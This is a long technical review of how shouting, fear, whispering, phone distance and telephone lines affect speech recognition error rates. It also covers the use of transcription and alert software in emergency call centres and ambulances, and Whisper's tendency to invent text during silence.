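Shouting takes these changes further, until the words become harder to recognise. A vowel consists of tones at multiples of the voice's pitch. A man speaking at 120 hertz produces about 25 of them below 3,000 hertz, enough to show the vowel's resonances in some detail. A scream at 600 hertz produces only five, and a resonance that falls between two of them barely shows in the spectrogram. Opening the jaw wide also raises the lowest resonance, so "bit" can sound more like "bet". Vowels gain more energy than consonants, which makes the consonants relatively faint.

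A shout close to the phone may also overload the microphone, which clips the peaks off the sound wave. Tay and colleagues found that clipping nearly quadrupled the average error rate on sentences read aloud. But Xie and colleagues report an error rate of only 1.5% for Qwen3-ASR on real recordings with overload and similar electronic distortion, so the harm seems to depend on how severe the clipping is.

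Fear tends to raise the pitch and shorten the breath, which breaks speech into fragments. Crying makes the voice crack and puts sobs between words. Some recognisers write text for sounds that aren't speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) collected such text by running Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The researchers had removed recordings of human voices, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sob also causes a recogniser to write text.

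A caller hiding from an intruder may whisper, which removes pitch from the voice. *AISHELL6-whisper* (2025) reports word error rates for Whisper large-v3 on English sentences that people both spoke aloud and whispered. For American speakers, the rate was 5.3% aloud and between 8 and 9% in a whisper. For Singaporean speakers, it was between 8 and 9% aloud and 19.0% in a whisper.

Sad or exhausted people often speak quietly and articulate loosely. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found that a slack vocal tract and a tongue held far forward can both raise error rates. Stumbling within a word could increase errors more than saying "um", and the effects were larger when several of these features occurred together.

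A recogniser trained mostly on calm speech has had few examples of shouting, fear or other emotion in the voice. There is also no single emotional voice to add to the training data. *The prosody of cheering in sports events* found that people cheering on runners raised their pitch and volume and slowed their speech, much as they would in noise, but cheers varied a great deal, both between people and from one cheer to the next.

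### Does a raised voice help or hurt a recogniser?

Experiments suggest that the Lombard effect's impact on speech recognition accuracy depends on how loud the noise is. *Detecting Lombard Speech Using Deep Learning Approach* states the usual view, that the effect makes recognition less accurate.

The most careful of these studies, *Investigating the Lombard Effect Influence on End-to-End Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Ma, Petridis and Pantic, 2019), used recordings of 54 people. Each person read 50 six-word commands in quiet and 50 with 80 dB of noise in their headphones. The microphone therefore picked up a raised voice with no noise, and the team could add any amount of chatter afterwards. The team also turned a copy of the raised voices down to the level of the ordinary ones, to separate the change in speaking style from the gain in loudness.

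A recogniser trained on ordinary voices at many noise levels did better on raised voices than on ordinary ones when the noise was 6 to 15 dB stronger than the speech. This held even when the raised voices were adjusted to the same level as ordinary ones, so the speaking style itself helped. In milder noise, raised voices gave more errors. When Ma and colleagues trained a separate recogniser for each noise level, it did up to four points worse on level-matched raised voices than on ordinary ones. Most tests mix noise into calm speech, so they will make a recogniser look too good in moderate noise and too bad in extreme noise. Most usable emergency audio is probably in the moderate range.

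These were small networks with a tiny vocabulary, and a current recogniser has probably trained on many more raised voices. *Synthesizing the Lombard Effect* (2026) makes the same separation using a synthetic voice, with clarity and vocal effort adjusted independently. At a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, clearer articulation substantially lowered the error rate in white noise and against another talker, while extra vocal effort alone did little except in heavy noise. Someone who speaks up and pronounces carefully is therefore easier to recognise than someone who only gets louder, as a panicking caller is more likely to do.

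Raised voices are fairly easy to add to training data. *Deep Speech* (2014), a forerunner of Baidu's Deep Speech 2, played loud noise through people's headphones while recording them, to make them raise their voices. In a version of Ma and colleagues' recogniser that also read lips, adding one raised-voice recording for every four ordinary ones closed half the gap with a recogniser trained entirely on raised voices.

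### Actors shouting at their phones

Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of emotion, shouting and distance in *BERSting at the Screams*. They hired 98 professional actors, who recorded themselves on smartphones at home without trying to keep the background quiet. An app gave each actor a phrase, an emotion and a place to put the phone, and the actor spoke, shouted and screamed the phrase. The 19 phone positions ranged from beside the face to the far side of a wall, and some had the phone in a bag or lying face down.

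The BERSt collection has 4,526 clips, about 3.75 hours in total, of actors saying 14 phrases. The actors say the same phrases whether they are playing fear or joy. Most of the phrases are nonsense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps", so a recogniser can't predict them from context. The table gives word error rates for three of the five recognisers tested. FastConformer is a transducer from NVIDIA.

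| Recordings | Whisper turbo | FastConformer | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22.3% | 34.4% | 70.3% |
| Disgust | 23.3% | 34.7% | 68.7% |
| Anger | 26.0% | 40.5% | 75.5% |
| Joy | 30.2% | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| Surprise | 32.9% | 46.7% | 81.8% |
| Fear | 34.1% | 45.4% | 82.6% |
| Sadness | 39.1% | 39.1% | 74.2% |
| Not shouted | 23.3% | 31.4% | 61.6% |
| Shouted | 37.4% | 52.3% | 94.8% |
| Phone near the body | 22.4% | 33.7% | 65.3% |
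| 1–2 metres away | 26.8% | 38.9% | 73.3% |
| Other side of the room | 32.1% | 44.4% | 85.4% |
| Outside the room | 45.3% | 53.4% | 92.9% |
| Neutral, not shouted, near the body | 17.9% | 25.0% | 49.7% |

Shouting raised every recogniser's error rate by at least 14 points. Extra volume alone should have helped the phones in the next room, so the change in the voice, or clipping in the nearer phones, must have outweighed any benefit from it. Tuttösí and colleagues measured much higher pitch in the shouted clips at every distance.

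Fear was among the two or three hardest emotions for all five recognisers. Sadness was the hardest for both versions of Whisper, but not for the others. Whisper turbo led FastConformer by 12 points on neutral clips but had no lead on sad ones. The people who prepared the recordings noticed that the actors often played sadness as loud sobbing, which was easy to confuse with joy or anger. Whisper may have transcribed the sobs as words, but the published scores don't separate inserted words from other errors.

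Even when a calm actor spoke with the phone close by, Whisper turbo got 17.9% of the words wrong (last row of the table). One reason is that the phrases are nonsense, and some of the nearby phones were in pockets or under a hand. Most phrases have only four or five words, so a single mistake gives an error rate of 25% or 20% for that phrase. A real caller who says "my husband isn't breathing" gives a recogniser far more context, so the differences between conditions are more useful than the error rates themselves.

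Those differences could be underestimates, because the team removed clips in which nobody could make out any speech, and these probably came mainly from the most distant phones. Also, nobody has checked whether listeners hear the emotions the actors intended.

Newer recognisers do moderately better on BERSt. Xie and colleagues list an error rate of 22.4% for the whole collection, compared with Whisper turbo's 29.6%. They don't name the recogniser beside that figure, but the neighbouring scores match those of Qwen3-ASR. They don't break the results down by emotion or loudness.

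### Anger and joy in online video

Ayllon and colleagues included emotional speech in RW-Voice-EQ, their test on online video and recorded conversation. The emotional part has 620 clips, about 50 minutes. Hume's own software sorted online speech into 15 emotions, and human raters then checked the labels. The results use three groups, based on whether the emotion is pleasant and how activated the speaker is (arousal).

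| Group | ElevenLabs Scribe | Qwen3-ASR | Top ten systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, fear and similar (unpleasant, high arousal) | 4.15% | 4.39% | – |
| Sadness, grief, pain, boredom, anxiety (unpleasant, low arousal) | – | – | 7.72–11.83% |
| Amusement, excitement, laughter (pleasant, high arousal) | 7.81% | 9.26% | – |

Each of the ten best systems had an error rate 3.3 to 5.1 points higher on the joyful group than on the angry and fearful one. Ayllon and colleagues think recognisers have trained on too little joyful speech. But laughter also breaks words apart, so it might cause errors even if the training data contained plenty of it.

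The sad and anxious group is much closer to the joyful group in error rate than to the third, though the paper describes it as lying between the two. No top-ten system had an error rate below 7.72% on sad and anxious speech, which is close to Scribe's rate for joy. A quietly anxious caller may therefore be nearly twice as hard to transcribe as an openly panicking one.

The test has no neutral speech for comparison. The nearest substitute is the same benchmark's accent clips, where the top ten systems had error rates of 4.4 to 7.0% on native English. Scribe and Qwen3-ASR had similar error rates on angry and fearful speech, which suggests that these emotions affected their accuracy little. But the speakers and what they say differ between the two sets.

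### Why the two tests disagree

The disagreement is mostly about fear. In BERSt, all five recognisers did better on anger than on joy, as did the top ten on online video. They also did worse on fear than on joy, but RW-Voice-EQ can't test this because it gives one score for anger and fear together. If most clips in that group were angry, the order would be the same in both tests. Averaging anger and fear in BERSt puts Whisper turbo at 30.0%, almost the same as its 30.2% for joy. The remaining conflict is about the size of the gap, since the two scores are almost equal in BERSt but one is close to double the other in RW-Voice-EQ.

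Wording probably explains part of it. Actors in BERSt said the same phrases in every emotion, while people in online video chose their own words. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) gives error rates for IEMOCAP, a collection of acted dialogues with more natural wording. The rates were 22.8% for anger, 29.5% for sadness, 36.3% for neutral speech and 38.9% for happiness. About 45% of the angry utterances had no more than ten words, compared with 61% of the neutral ones. Short utterances give a recogniser less context, which may be why neutral speech had a higher error rate than angry speech. Angry people in online videos may also talk in long, complete sentences, which would be easier to transcribe regardless of the voice.

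The recordings differ too. Someone filming a complaint usually holds the phone at arm's length, while BERSt's actors screamed with the phone beside their faces or on the other side of a wall. Software that identifies emotions by sound may favour clear recordings, where emotion is easiest to detect. Actors told to scream in fear may exaggerate, and people who are really frightened might not post the video.

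Newer recognisers account for some of the difference in overall error rates, but probably not for the ranking of the emotions. Ayllon and colleagues also ran Whisper turbo and FastConformer, so publishing the emotion scores for both would show how much the choice of recogniser matters.

For a call centre, BERSt is the better guide to callers who scream or have dropped the phone across the room, and RW-Voice-EQ to upset callers who speak in sentences near a microphone. On this evidence, fear in a voice doesn't by itself make a transcript useless, but shouting and distance can.

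### Speech under real stress

Actors and online videos are substitutes for recordings of people in danger. SUSAS (Speech Under Simulated and Actual Stress), described in 1997, was an early dataset that included real stress. It has single words that people spoke on amusement-park rides and in helicopters. But single words leave out the broken sentences of a frightened caller, and Tuttösí and colleagues note that SUSAS doesn't vary the distance to the microphone. The radio traffic from the Charleston fire contains whole messages spoken in real fear, but the radio damaged the sound so badly that nobody can tell how many errors the fear caused.

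*TRIDENT* (2025), a design for handling emergency calls in the Caribbean, treats failed recognition as useful information. It argues that stress raises a caller's pitch and volume and weakens self-control, so that people slip from standard English into creole. Recognisers have rarely been trained on creole, so their confidence drops. If confidence falls below 0.7 and the voice also sounds distressed, the system treats the caller as being in real trouble.

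The model is theoretical, and the paper's curve linking stress to confidence is an illustration of it. A calm caller with a strong accent on a bad line could also produce low confidence. The recognizer could also assign high confidence to a fluent but wrong transcript of a frightened caller, since confidence scores missed most ordinary mistakes on police radio. Low confidence might still be useful as one reason among several for passing a call to a person quickly, but treating high confidence as a sign that a caller is safe would be dangerous.

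Synthetic voices are so far a poor substitute for recordings of real distress. *ASR for Affective Speech* (2026) found that computer-generated emotional speech raised error rates, mainly through wrong words rather than missing or added ones. But many of the clips from two of the voice generators scored low on arousal, so training on them would not prepare a recogniser for screaming. Engineers can also alter ordinary recordings. Tuttösí and colleagues cite work on Telugu, an Indian language, that varied the pitch, energy and speed of training speech to imitate emotion. *Shouted Speech Compensation for Speaker Verification Robust to Vocal Effort Conditions* (2020) instead corrected the measurements of shouted speech towards those of normal speech, which cut errors by up to 13.8%. However, those errors were in identifying the speaker, and the method may not help as much with recognising words.

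### Separating fear from loudness and distance

One useful number is available almost for free. The effect of fear alone, for a caller with the phone at hand, is

WER(fear, not shouted, near the body) − WER(neutral, not shouted, near the body)

Tuttösí and colleagues published the second term, which is 17.9% for Whisper turbo, but not the first. Their recordings are public, so anyone can calculate the first term. By a rough count, the calculation would use only about a hundred short clips, which is enough to distinguish a large effect from no effect.

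A better dataset would record each person saying the same sentences calmly and in fear, at normal volume and shouting, with several phones recording at once from different distances. The phones would capture the same shout at every distance, whereas BERSt's actors had to perform again each time they moved the phone. An extra microphone, with its gain set low enough not to overload, would show how much of the damage came from clipping. The sentences should include nonsense and things that callers say. Some speakers should also hear noise in headphones, much as in *Does the Lombard Effect Improve Emotional Communication in Noise?* (2019), which analysed emotional speech acted in noise.

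Since it would be unethical to terrify volunteers, researchers could record firefighters and police officers during demanding exercises, using heart-rate monitors to confirm the stress. They could also take real emergency calls and ask calm speakers to repeat the callers' words over a similar phone line, so that the two versions differ mainly in the voice. Human listeners should transcribe both versions too, so that the recogniser isn't blamed for missing words that nobody can understand.

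If most of the extra errors disappeared once shouting and clipping were removed, call centres could gain a lot by handling loud sound better and training recognisers on raised voices, which are easy to record. If fearful speech were still hard to recognise at normal volume, recognisers would need training on recordings of distressed callers, which are much harder to obtain.

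## Emergency calls and ambulance work

Emergency call centres have begun to use speech recognition, but few published studies report how accurately it transcribes their calls. In a small Norwegian test on real calls, the word error rate was around 80%. Even so, software has picked out many strokes and cardiac arrests from automatic transcripts, probably because the important facts tend to come up more than once in a call. But in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, dispatchers who saw the software's alerts recognised about as many cardiac arrests as dispatchers who didn't.

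### Use in call centres

Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications staff published on 3 December. The figure includes uses other than transcription and centres that are only evaluating AI, so the share with live transcription is probably much smaller. That share could grow quickly, because the staff named call transcription among the routine tasks where AI should start.

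Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A later EMS1 article, *Tech officer* (2026), reports that a 2019 memo had warned of bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The department had not addressed the warning when it began using the technology on live calls in 2023. Experts have called for the department to stop using it until a public evaluation is complete.

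Research on other medical speech gives the warning some support. *Using automated syllable counting to detect missing information in speech transcripts* compared human and machine transcripts of recordings made with an app and found an average error rate of 17% for healthy people and 45% for patients. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of studies in health care, cites higher error rates for Black speakers. Neither result shows how large the gaps would be on Seattle's calls.

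### What the telephone adds

Mobile phone calls, like police radio, lose high frequencies, and they also lose short pieces of speech when the signal is weak. A caller may put the phone on the floor to start chest compressions while relatives shout nearby, and may switch languages under stress. *TRIDENT* cites work in which fine-tuning cut the error rate on Jamaican Patois from 89% to 30%, but warns that training on broadcasts doesn't prepare a recogniser for the noise and emotion of an emergency.

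*TeleASR-Amharic* (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the telephone line itself. Eight people acted out customer service calls in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, recording 30.6 hours on smartphones in a studio. The researchers then used software to degrade the recordings, imitating faults they had heard in real calls on Ethiopia's telephone network. The table gives the reported word error rates for two recognisers, one specialised in Amharic and one multilingual model with a language-model decoder.

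| Condition | Ethio-ASR-Amharic | OmniASR-LLM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean studio recording | 40.6% | 31.6% |
| The same, 15 dB quieter | 40.6% | 31.8% |
| Simulated ordinary phone line | 49.3% | 84.3% |
| Simulated poor 2G line with dropouts | 79.4% | – |

Lowering the volume of the voice made almost no difference, so when a caller holds the phone away, recognition probably suffers because the microphone picks up noise and echo. The multilingual model was better on studio audio but far worse on phone audio.

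On the poor line, the specialised model made almost twice as many errors as in the studio. Marilign and colleagues' headline comparison, a rise in error rate from 23% to 79%, is less fair because the 23% comes from a different set of recordings, in which people read aloud. The poor line also combined a narrow frequency range, heavy noise, distortion, hum and up to three gaps of at most a fifth of a second, so it is unclear which of these caused the extra errors. The codec alone may matter less, since Tay and colleagues found that a mobile codec added only about one percentage point to the error rate on read English.

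Fine-tuning on more speech, with simulated faults added to a tenth of it, lowered the word error rate on the poor line from 79.4% to 60.7%. Most of the gain came from the extra speech.

Real telephone recordings can be as bad. In the study of clinical speech, the average error rate was 63% for telephone recordings and 24% for the better-quality app recordings, though the speakers and tasks may also have differed between the two sets. Human transcripts of the telephone recordings averaged 337 words and machine transcripts only 180, so missing words must have caused most of the errors.

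### Error rates on real calls

The Norwegian test comes from a public research project in Bergen that aims to help operators recognise strokes. The team started with NB-Whisper, a version of Whisper that Norway's National Library had fine-tuned on Norwegian speech. *Whispering in Norwegian* (Kummervold, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2024) reports that NB-Whisper had error rates of 6.6% and 2.2% on two public tests. *Artificial Intelligence Support in Medical Emergency Calls* (Brattebø, 2025) reports an error rate of 83% on real calls to 113, the medical emergency number. Fine-tuning on 69 transcribed recordings lowered that only to 78%.

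*Automatic Transcription of Norwegian Medical Emergency Calls*, by Persia, Lundervold and colleagues, gives an example of such errors. The speaker was a trained operator giving a standard greeting, not a frightened caller. The fine-tuned model wrote the Norwegian for "hello, this is the medical emergency line, yes", while the original model wrote "hello little president telephone yes".

The team tested the models on only nine recordings, so the five-point improvement could be chance. Some of the 83% may also come from scoring, because Norwegian dialects differ greatly from the written language and the team doesn't describe how it cleaned up the text. But spelling differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 83% and the public scores. Brattebø nevertheless says the speech-to-text part works well, presumably because it is good enough for the stroke software.

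Privacy is the main reason such measurements are rare. Emergency calls contain names, addresses and medical details, and people in distress are in no position to consent to research. According to Helse Bergen's *Artificial Intelligence Support in Medical Emergency Calls (AISMEC)*, the project wrote to every patient whose data it used and let them opt out. The team now wants to test its system on about 50,000 unselected calls, but the regional ethics committee has so far refused permission.

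In Denmark, data protection law stopped Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) from transcribing medical helpline calls by hand for *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*. Without reference transcripts, they couldn't calculate a word error rate. Abi Kanaan, Couchot and colleagues transcribed 4,167 real French emergency calls with Whisper for *Combining a multi-feature neural network with multi-task learning*, but a confidentiality agreement with the fire service prevents them from sharing the data or the models.

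Companies that sell speech recognition to call centres may have permission to measure its accuracy on their customers' calls. But they would have little reason to publish a figure like Norway's, and a centre that has already bought the product may not want to publish one either.

### Useful alerts from poor transcripts

Wenstrup and colleagues measured accuracy by how well software could detect strokes from the transcripts. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts calls into categories, on about 1.5 million calls and tested it on 344,030 later ones, of which 757 concerned strokes. The classifier found 63.0% of the strokes, compared with 52.7% for the call-takers. Of its alerts, 24.9% were correct, compared with 17.1% of the call-takers' stroke suspicions.

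Repetition helps to explain how this can work. Suppose a recogniser loses half of all words at random, and some sign of the illness comes up k times in a call. The chance that at least one mention survives is

P(at least one survives) = 1 − 0.5^k

If a speech recognizer has a 50% chance of getting a word right each time it is spoken, and its errors are independent, a stroke symptom that the caller mentions four times has a 94% chance of being transcribed correctly at least once. A house number given once has only a 50% chance. The same transcript can therefore be good enough to suggest a stroke but too unreliable for sending an ambulance to the right address.

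The call-takers also helped the classifier. The word "ambulance" counted most strongly towards a prediction of stroke, and a helpline call-taker may say it after already suspecting something serious. Other strong signs were "blood clot", "double vision" and "left". Wenstrup and colleagues stress that the software depends on a skilled person asking the right questions, so its results don't show how well it would work with an automated call-taker.

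Researchers detecting strokes from emergency calls chose between speech recognisers by testing which one led to the best stroke detection. An older recogniser trained on Danish emergency calls did slightly better than Whisper, which supports training on local calls. The researchers also warn that word error rate could have led to the wrong choice. A recogniser that writes "clot" for "clots" and drops every "uh" may have a higher word error rate than one that misses only "haemorrhage", yet be more useful to the stroke classifier.

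Brattebø reports that the Norwegian software detected 81% of strokes despite the very poor transcripts, and that 54% of its alerts were correct. He doesn't say whether this result used only the transcripts or also the hospital records, prescriptions and blood tests that the project had linked to them. The 54% would be lower in daily use, because strokes would make up a smaller share of calls than in the test. The reported figures, including a specificity of 80% (the share of non-stroke calls that raised no alert), imply that about 22% of the test calls were strokes. If strokes made up 2% of calls, only about 8% of the alerts would be correct.

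Abi Kanaan and colleagues' classifier labelled the French calls as severe or not severe with 71.3% accuracy. Half the calls were severe, so guessing would have scored 50%. Their best version also used the caller's emotions, the timing of the call and the victim's age, sex and location, so not all of that accuracy came from the words.

### The cardiac arrest trial

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher needs to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to give chest compressions. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, 2019) tested software from the Danish company Corti on past calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service. The software transcribed each call and searched the transcript for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised arrests after a median of 44 seconds, ten seconds sooner than the dispatchers.

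The service then ran the software on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, report almost the same accuracy as on past calls:

| | Software, past calls | Dispatchers, past calls | Software, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
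| Suspected arrests that were real | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

During the live period, the system showed dispatchers a random half of its alerts and hid the rest. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that had triggered an alert. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of them when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average in both groups. Dispatchers gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of the calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of the others, also not a significant difference.

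In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still didn't recognise the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers often didn't follow the alerts and may need more training. False alarms are a likely reason, since more than four out of five alerts were wrong and dispatchers, who deal with one alert at a time, soon learn that most are false. Acting on every alert would have added 1,519 urgent ambulance dispatches, an overall increase of 2.7%, which may be acceptable if it means finding more arrests.

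The software also had little room to improve recognition in this trial. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 percentage points. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a gain of 10. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. This rules out a large benefit, but a smaller one is still possible and could save lives. Wenstrup and colleagues report that Copenhagen has since put the software into daily use.

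The software's lead over dispatchers also depends on the city. *Description of call handling in emergency medical dispatch centres in Scandinavia* found that dispatchers recognised 71% of cardiac arrests in Copenhagen, 83% in Stockholm and 96% in Oslo, in calls where nobody had yet begun chest compressions. Software that finds 85% would have helped most in Copenhagen and might have added little in Oslo. The software also missed a quarter of all calls during the trial because of downtime, and accuracy scores don't include those missed calls.

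### Ambulance crews

Ambulance crews need their hands to treat patients and often write their records after the patient has reached hospital. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings*, cite an old estimate that nearly 40% of the fields in such records are missing or wrong. Automatic transcription of the crew's speech could therefore be useful even if it contained some errors.

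In 2023, Luo and colleagues tested four commercial speech recognisers on 40 recordings of training exercises. Working ambulance staff treated mannequins of sick children in a mock ambulance, with several people talking at once and a distraught parent in the background. A single microphone recorded each exercise. Software then searched each transcript for the details that belong in the patient's record. The scores below are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

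| Detail | Google | OpenAI | Amazon | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Blood pressure | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Medication | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Treatment | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Airway | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average per recording | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Medication and treatment made up more than a third of the details, and even Google got only a little over half of those words right. One recogniser changed "clonidine", the drug a child had swallowed in one exercise, to "Klonopin", a different drug. The scoring was fairly generous, because the scoring software looked for the best-matching phrase near the right moment. Newer recognisers would probably do better.

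Google had the highest word error rate of the four, although it preserved the most medical information. One reason was that it transcribed more sounds such as "uh-uh", which can be answers to questions like "Is he breathing?" The review of studies in health care cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems got "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them.

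Two further studies suggest that ambulance conversations remain difficult for speech recognisers. *EgoEMS* (2025) compared four recognisers on ten recordings of emergency medical conversation. The best, Gemini 2.5, had an error rate of 31%, even with a prompt that described the setting and told it to ignore background noise. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 recognisers on 480 recordings of conversations between responders and bystanders. The error rate for a whole conversation did not always predict the error rate for the symptoms mentioned in it.

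### Synthetic voices in ambulance noise

In *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (2025), Moser, Stanic and Sariyar tested six recognisers on 1,980 recordings of invented German emergency dialogues. They made the recordings by having a synthetic voice read 99 dialogues and adding four kinds of noise at five levels. They also scored diagnoses, procedures and drug names separately. The most accurate system was recapp, a commercial Swiss product based on Whisper. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the error rate, starting from recapp with traffic noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 18 dB.

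| Change | All words | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|
| SNR of 8 dB | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| SNR of 3 dB | +6.2 | +5.7 |
| SNR of −2 dB | +19.6 | +16.7 |
| Ambulance interior instead of traffic | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Crowded station instead of traffic | +7.9 | +6.7 |
| Whisper turbo instead of recapp | +2.6 | +2.6 |
| RescueSpeech instead of recapp | +51.8 | +34.4 |

Errors rose slowly until the noise was nearly as loud as the speech, then climbed steeply. In noise louder than that, moving the microphone closer to the speaker could help more than switching from one good recogniser to another. In station noise, the recognisers made substitutions such as "intranasal" for "intravenous". The word list used for the separate medical-term score leaves out important everyday descriptions such as "no pulse" and "short of breath".

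RescueSpeech did worst, although its makers had fine-tuned it on German rescue dialogues. Moser and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training audio, about an hour, whereas recapp was trained on thousands of hours of Swiss and standard German. But 41 minutes of local radio greatly improved Whisper at Daytona Beach. The results probably differ because Whisper was tested on radio from the same control tower it was trained on, while RescueSpeech was tested on new voices, new noises and a different set of medical terms.

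Background chatter added less than one percentage point to the error rate, but it was indistinct speech, as in a restaurant or household. A relative shouting next to the patient would probably raise the error rate more.

Synthetic dialogues are useful for comparing the effects of different noises, because everything else stays the same, but they can't show how often a recogniser fails in a real ambulance. A synthetic voice doesn't gasp, hesitate, get louder over a siren or stop mid-word when the patient's condition changes. Moser and colleagues think their synthetic voices may have made the task too hard in some ways, since recognisers train mostly on natural speech, and too easy in others. Even realistic acting may give misleading results. *TRIDENT* cites a study in which emotion-recognition software was 63% accurate on laboratory recordings but 45.6% accurate on real emergency calls.

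### Testing on real calls without releasing them

A call centre could measure accuracy without any recordings leaving the building. Its staff would transcribe a few hundred randomly chosen calls and run several recognisers on them using the centre's computers. The centre would publish only the scores, with separate results for callers and dispatchers and separate error rates for addresses, phone numbers and symptoms. It should also compare error rates across callers with different accents, languages and disabilities that affect speech, which would address the warning in Seattle's memo.

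The same classifier should then process both the human and the machine transcript of every call. Any strokes or cardiac arrests that it found only in the human transcript would be cases missed because of poor machine transcription. If there were hardly any, centres that want alerts could stop worrying about word error rate and work on reducing false alarms. Actors and a synthetic voice could also re-record some of the conversations, with the names changed, to show whether these cheaper tests rank recognisers in the same order as real calls do.

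Finding out whether alerts help dispatchers would take a much larger trial. If the 2.6-point gain in Copenhagen were real, a trial would need about 3,500 confirmed cardiac arrests for an 80% chance of detecting it. The Copenhagen trial collected 654 in 16 months, and at that rate one city would need about seven years. Several cities would have to run the trial together, preferably ones where dispatchers still miss many arrests.

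## Invented text, wrong numbers and other errors that change decisions

When a recogniser turns "unit fourteen twelve on scene at kedzie" into "unit forty twelve on the scene at", it makes three errors in seven words and loses the unit number and the street. Another might write "uh unit fourteen twelve is on the scene at kedzie", which keeps all the information but has the same word error rate, unless the scoring software deletes the "uh".

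Word error rate is a poor guide to which of two systems with similar scores is safer. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* gives the example of "I was at home", which a recogniser might turn into "he was at home", "I was home" or "I was not at home". All three have an error rate of 25%, but only "I was home" would be harmless in a police interview. Defenders of the measure point out that it requires no judgement about which words matter. It is good enough to separate a system with a 5% error rate from one with a 50% error rate, because a recogniser that gets half its words wrong will also lose many important ones.

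### How often an address comes through whole

An address such as "forty two seventeen south kedzie avenue" has six words, and one wrong word can send a car to the wrong place. If each word has an independent chance e of being wrong, the whole address is transcribed correctly with probability (1 − e)^6. That probability is 74% when 5% of words are wrong, and 15% at 27%, the error rate of the best fine-tuned recogniser on Chicago police radio.

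Real errors are not independent. A burst of static can wipe out several neighbouring words, and a decoder that has written one wrong word uses it as context for the next. On Indiana's emergency radio, Gartner and colleagues found that messages fell into two clusters, one with few errors and one in which the recogniser failed completely. In the extreme case, where every error falls in a message that is lost entirely, far more addresses survive:

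| Words wrong | Addresses intact, independent errors | Addresses intact, errors only in wholly lost messages |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 95% |
| 27% | 15% | 73% |

The true figure would lie between these extremes if address words were as easy to recognize as other words, but numbers and street names are probably harder. The 27% includes added words, and only about 23% of the words in Chicago were wrong or missing. Using 23% would raise the estimate that assumes independent errors from 15% to 21%. The calculation is therefore only a guide, and a police department would do better to count how many addresses are transcribed correctly from its own recordings.

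How errors cluster also affects whether a dispatcher notices them. A dispatcher who sees a completely garbled message will ask for a repeat, but has no reason to ask when an otherwise perfect message contains one wrong digit.

### Invented text in Whisper

Speech recognisers sometimes output words that nobody spoke, often in fluent sentences. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short interview recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of the recordings, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences, usually after transcribing the real words well. When one speaker said a firefighter or other rescuer might be coming, Whisper added a warning about "at least one worker who sustained critical shock".

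Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some contained descriptions of violence, some contained false names, relationships or illnesses, and some contained phrases typical of a video presenter or directions to a website. The 1% rate of invented text is probably too low, because the researchers looked for recordings that Whisper transcribed differently on two runs and would have missed any text it invented identically both times.

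In December 2023, Whisper invented text on only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI invented nothing comparable on the same recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen these recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison was unlikely to show where the other services failed.

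### Why silence produces words

Whisper's decoder leaves a silent recording blank only if it outputs its end-of-text symbol before any words, and it has had little training in doing this. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that collections of training speech usually contain only the stretches where someone is talking. When nobody speaks, the audio doesn't favor any sentence over another, so the output depends on the decoder's language prior, the probabilities it has learned for different word sequences. The result is often a phrase such as "thank you for watching".

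Pauses and background noise within a conversation also cause invented text. In the *Careless Whisper* recordings of people with aphasia, 41% of the time was free of speech, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings. For speakers without aphasia, the figures were 15% and 1.2%.

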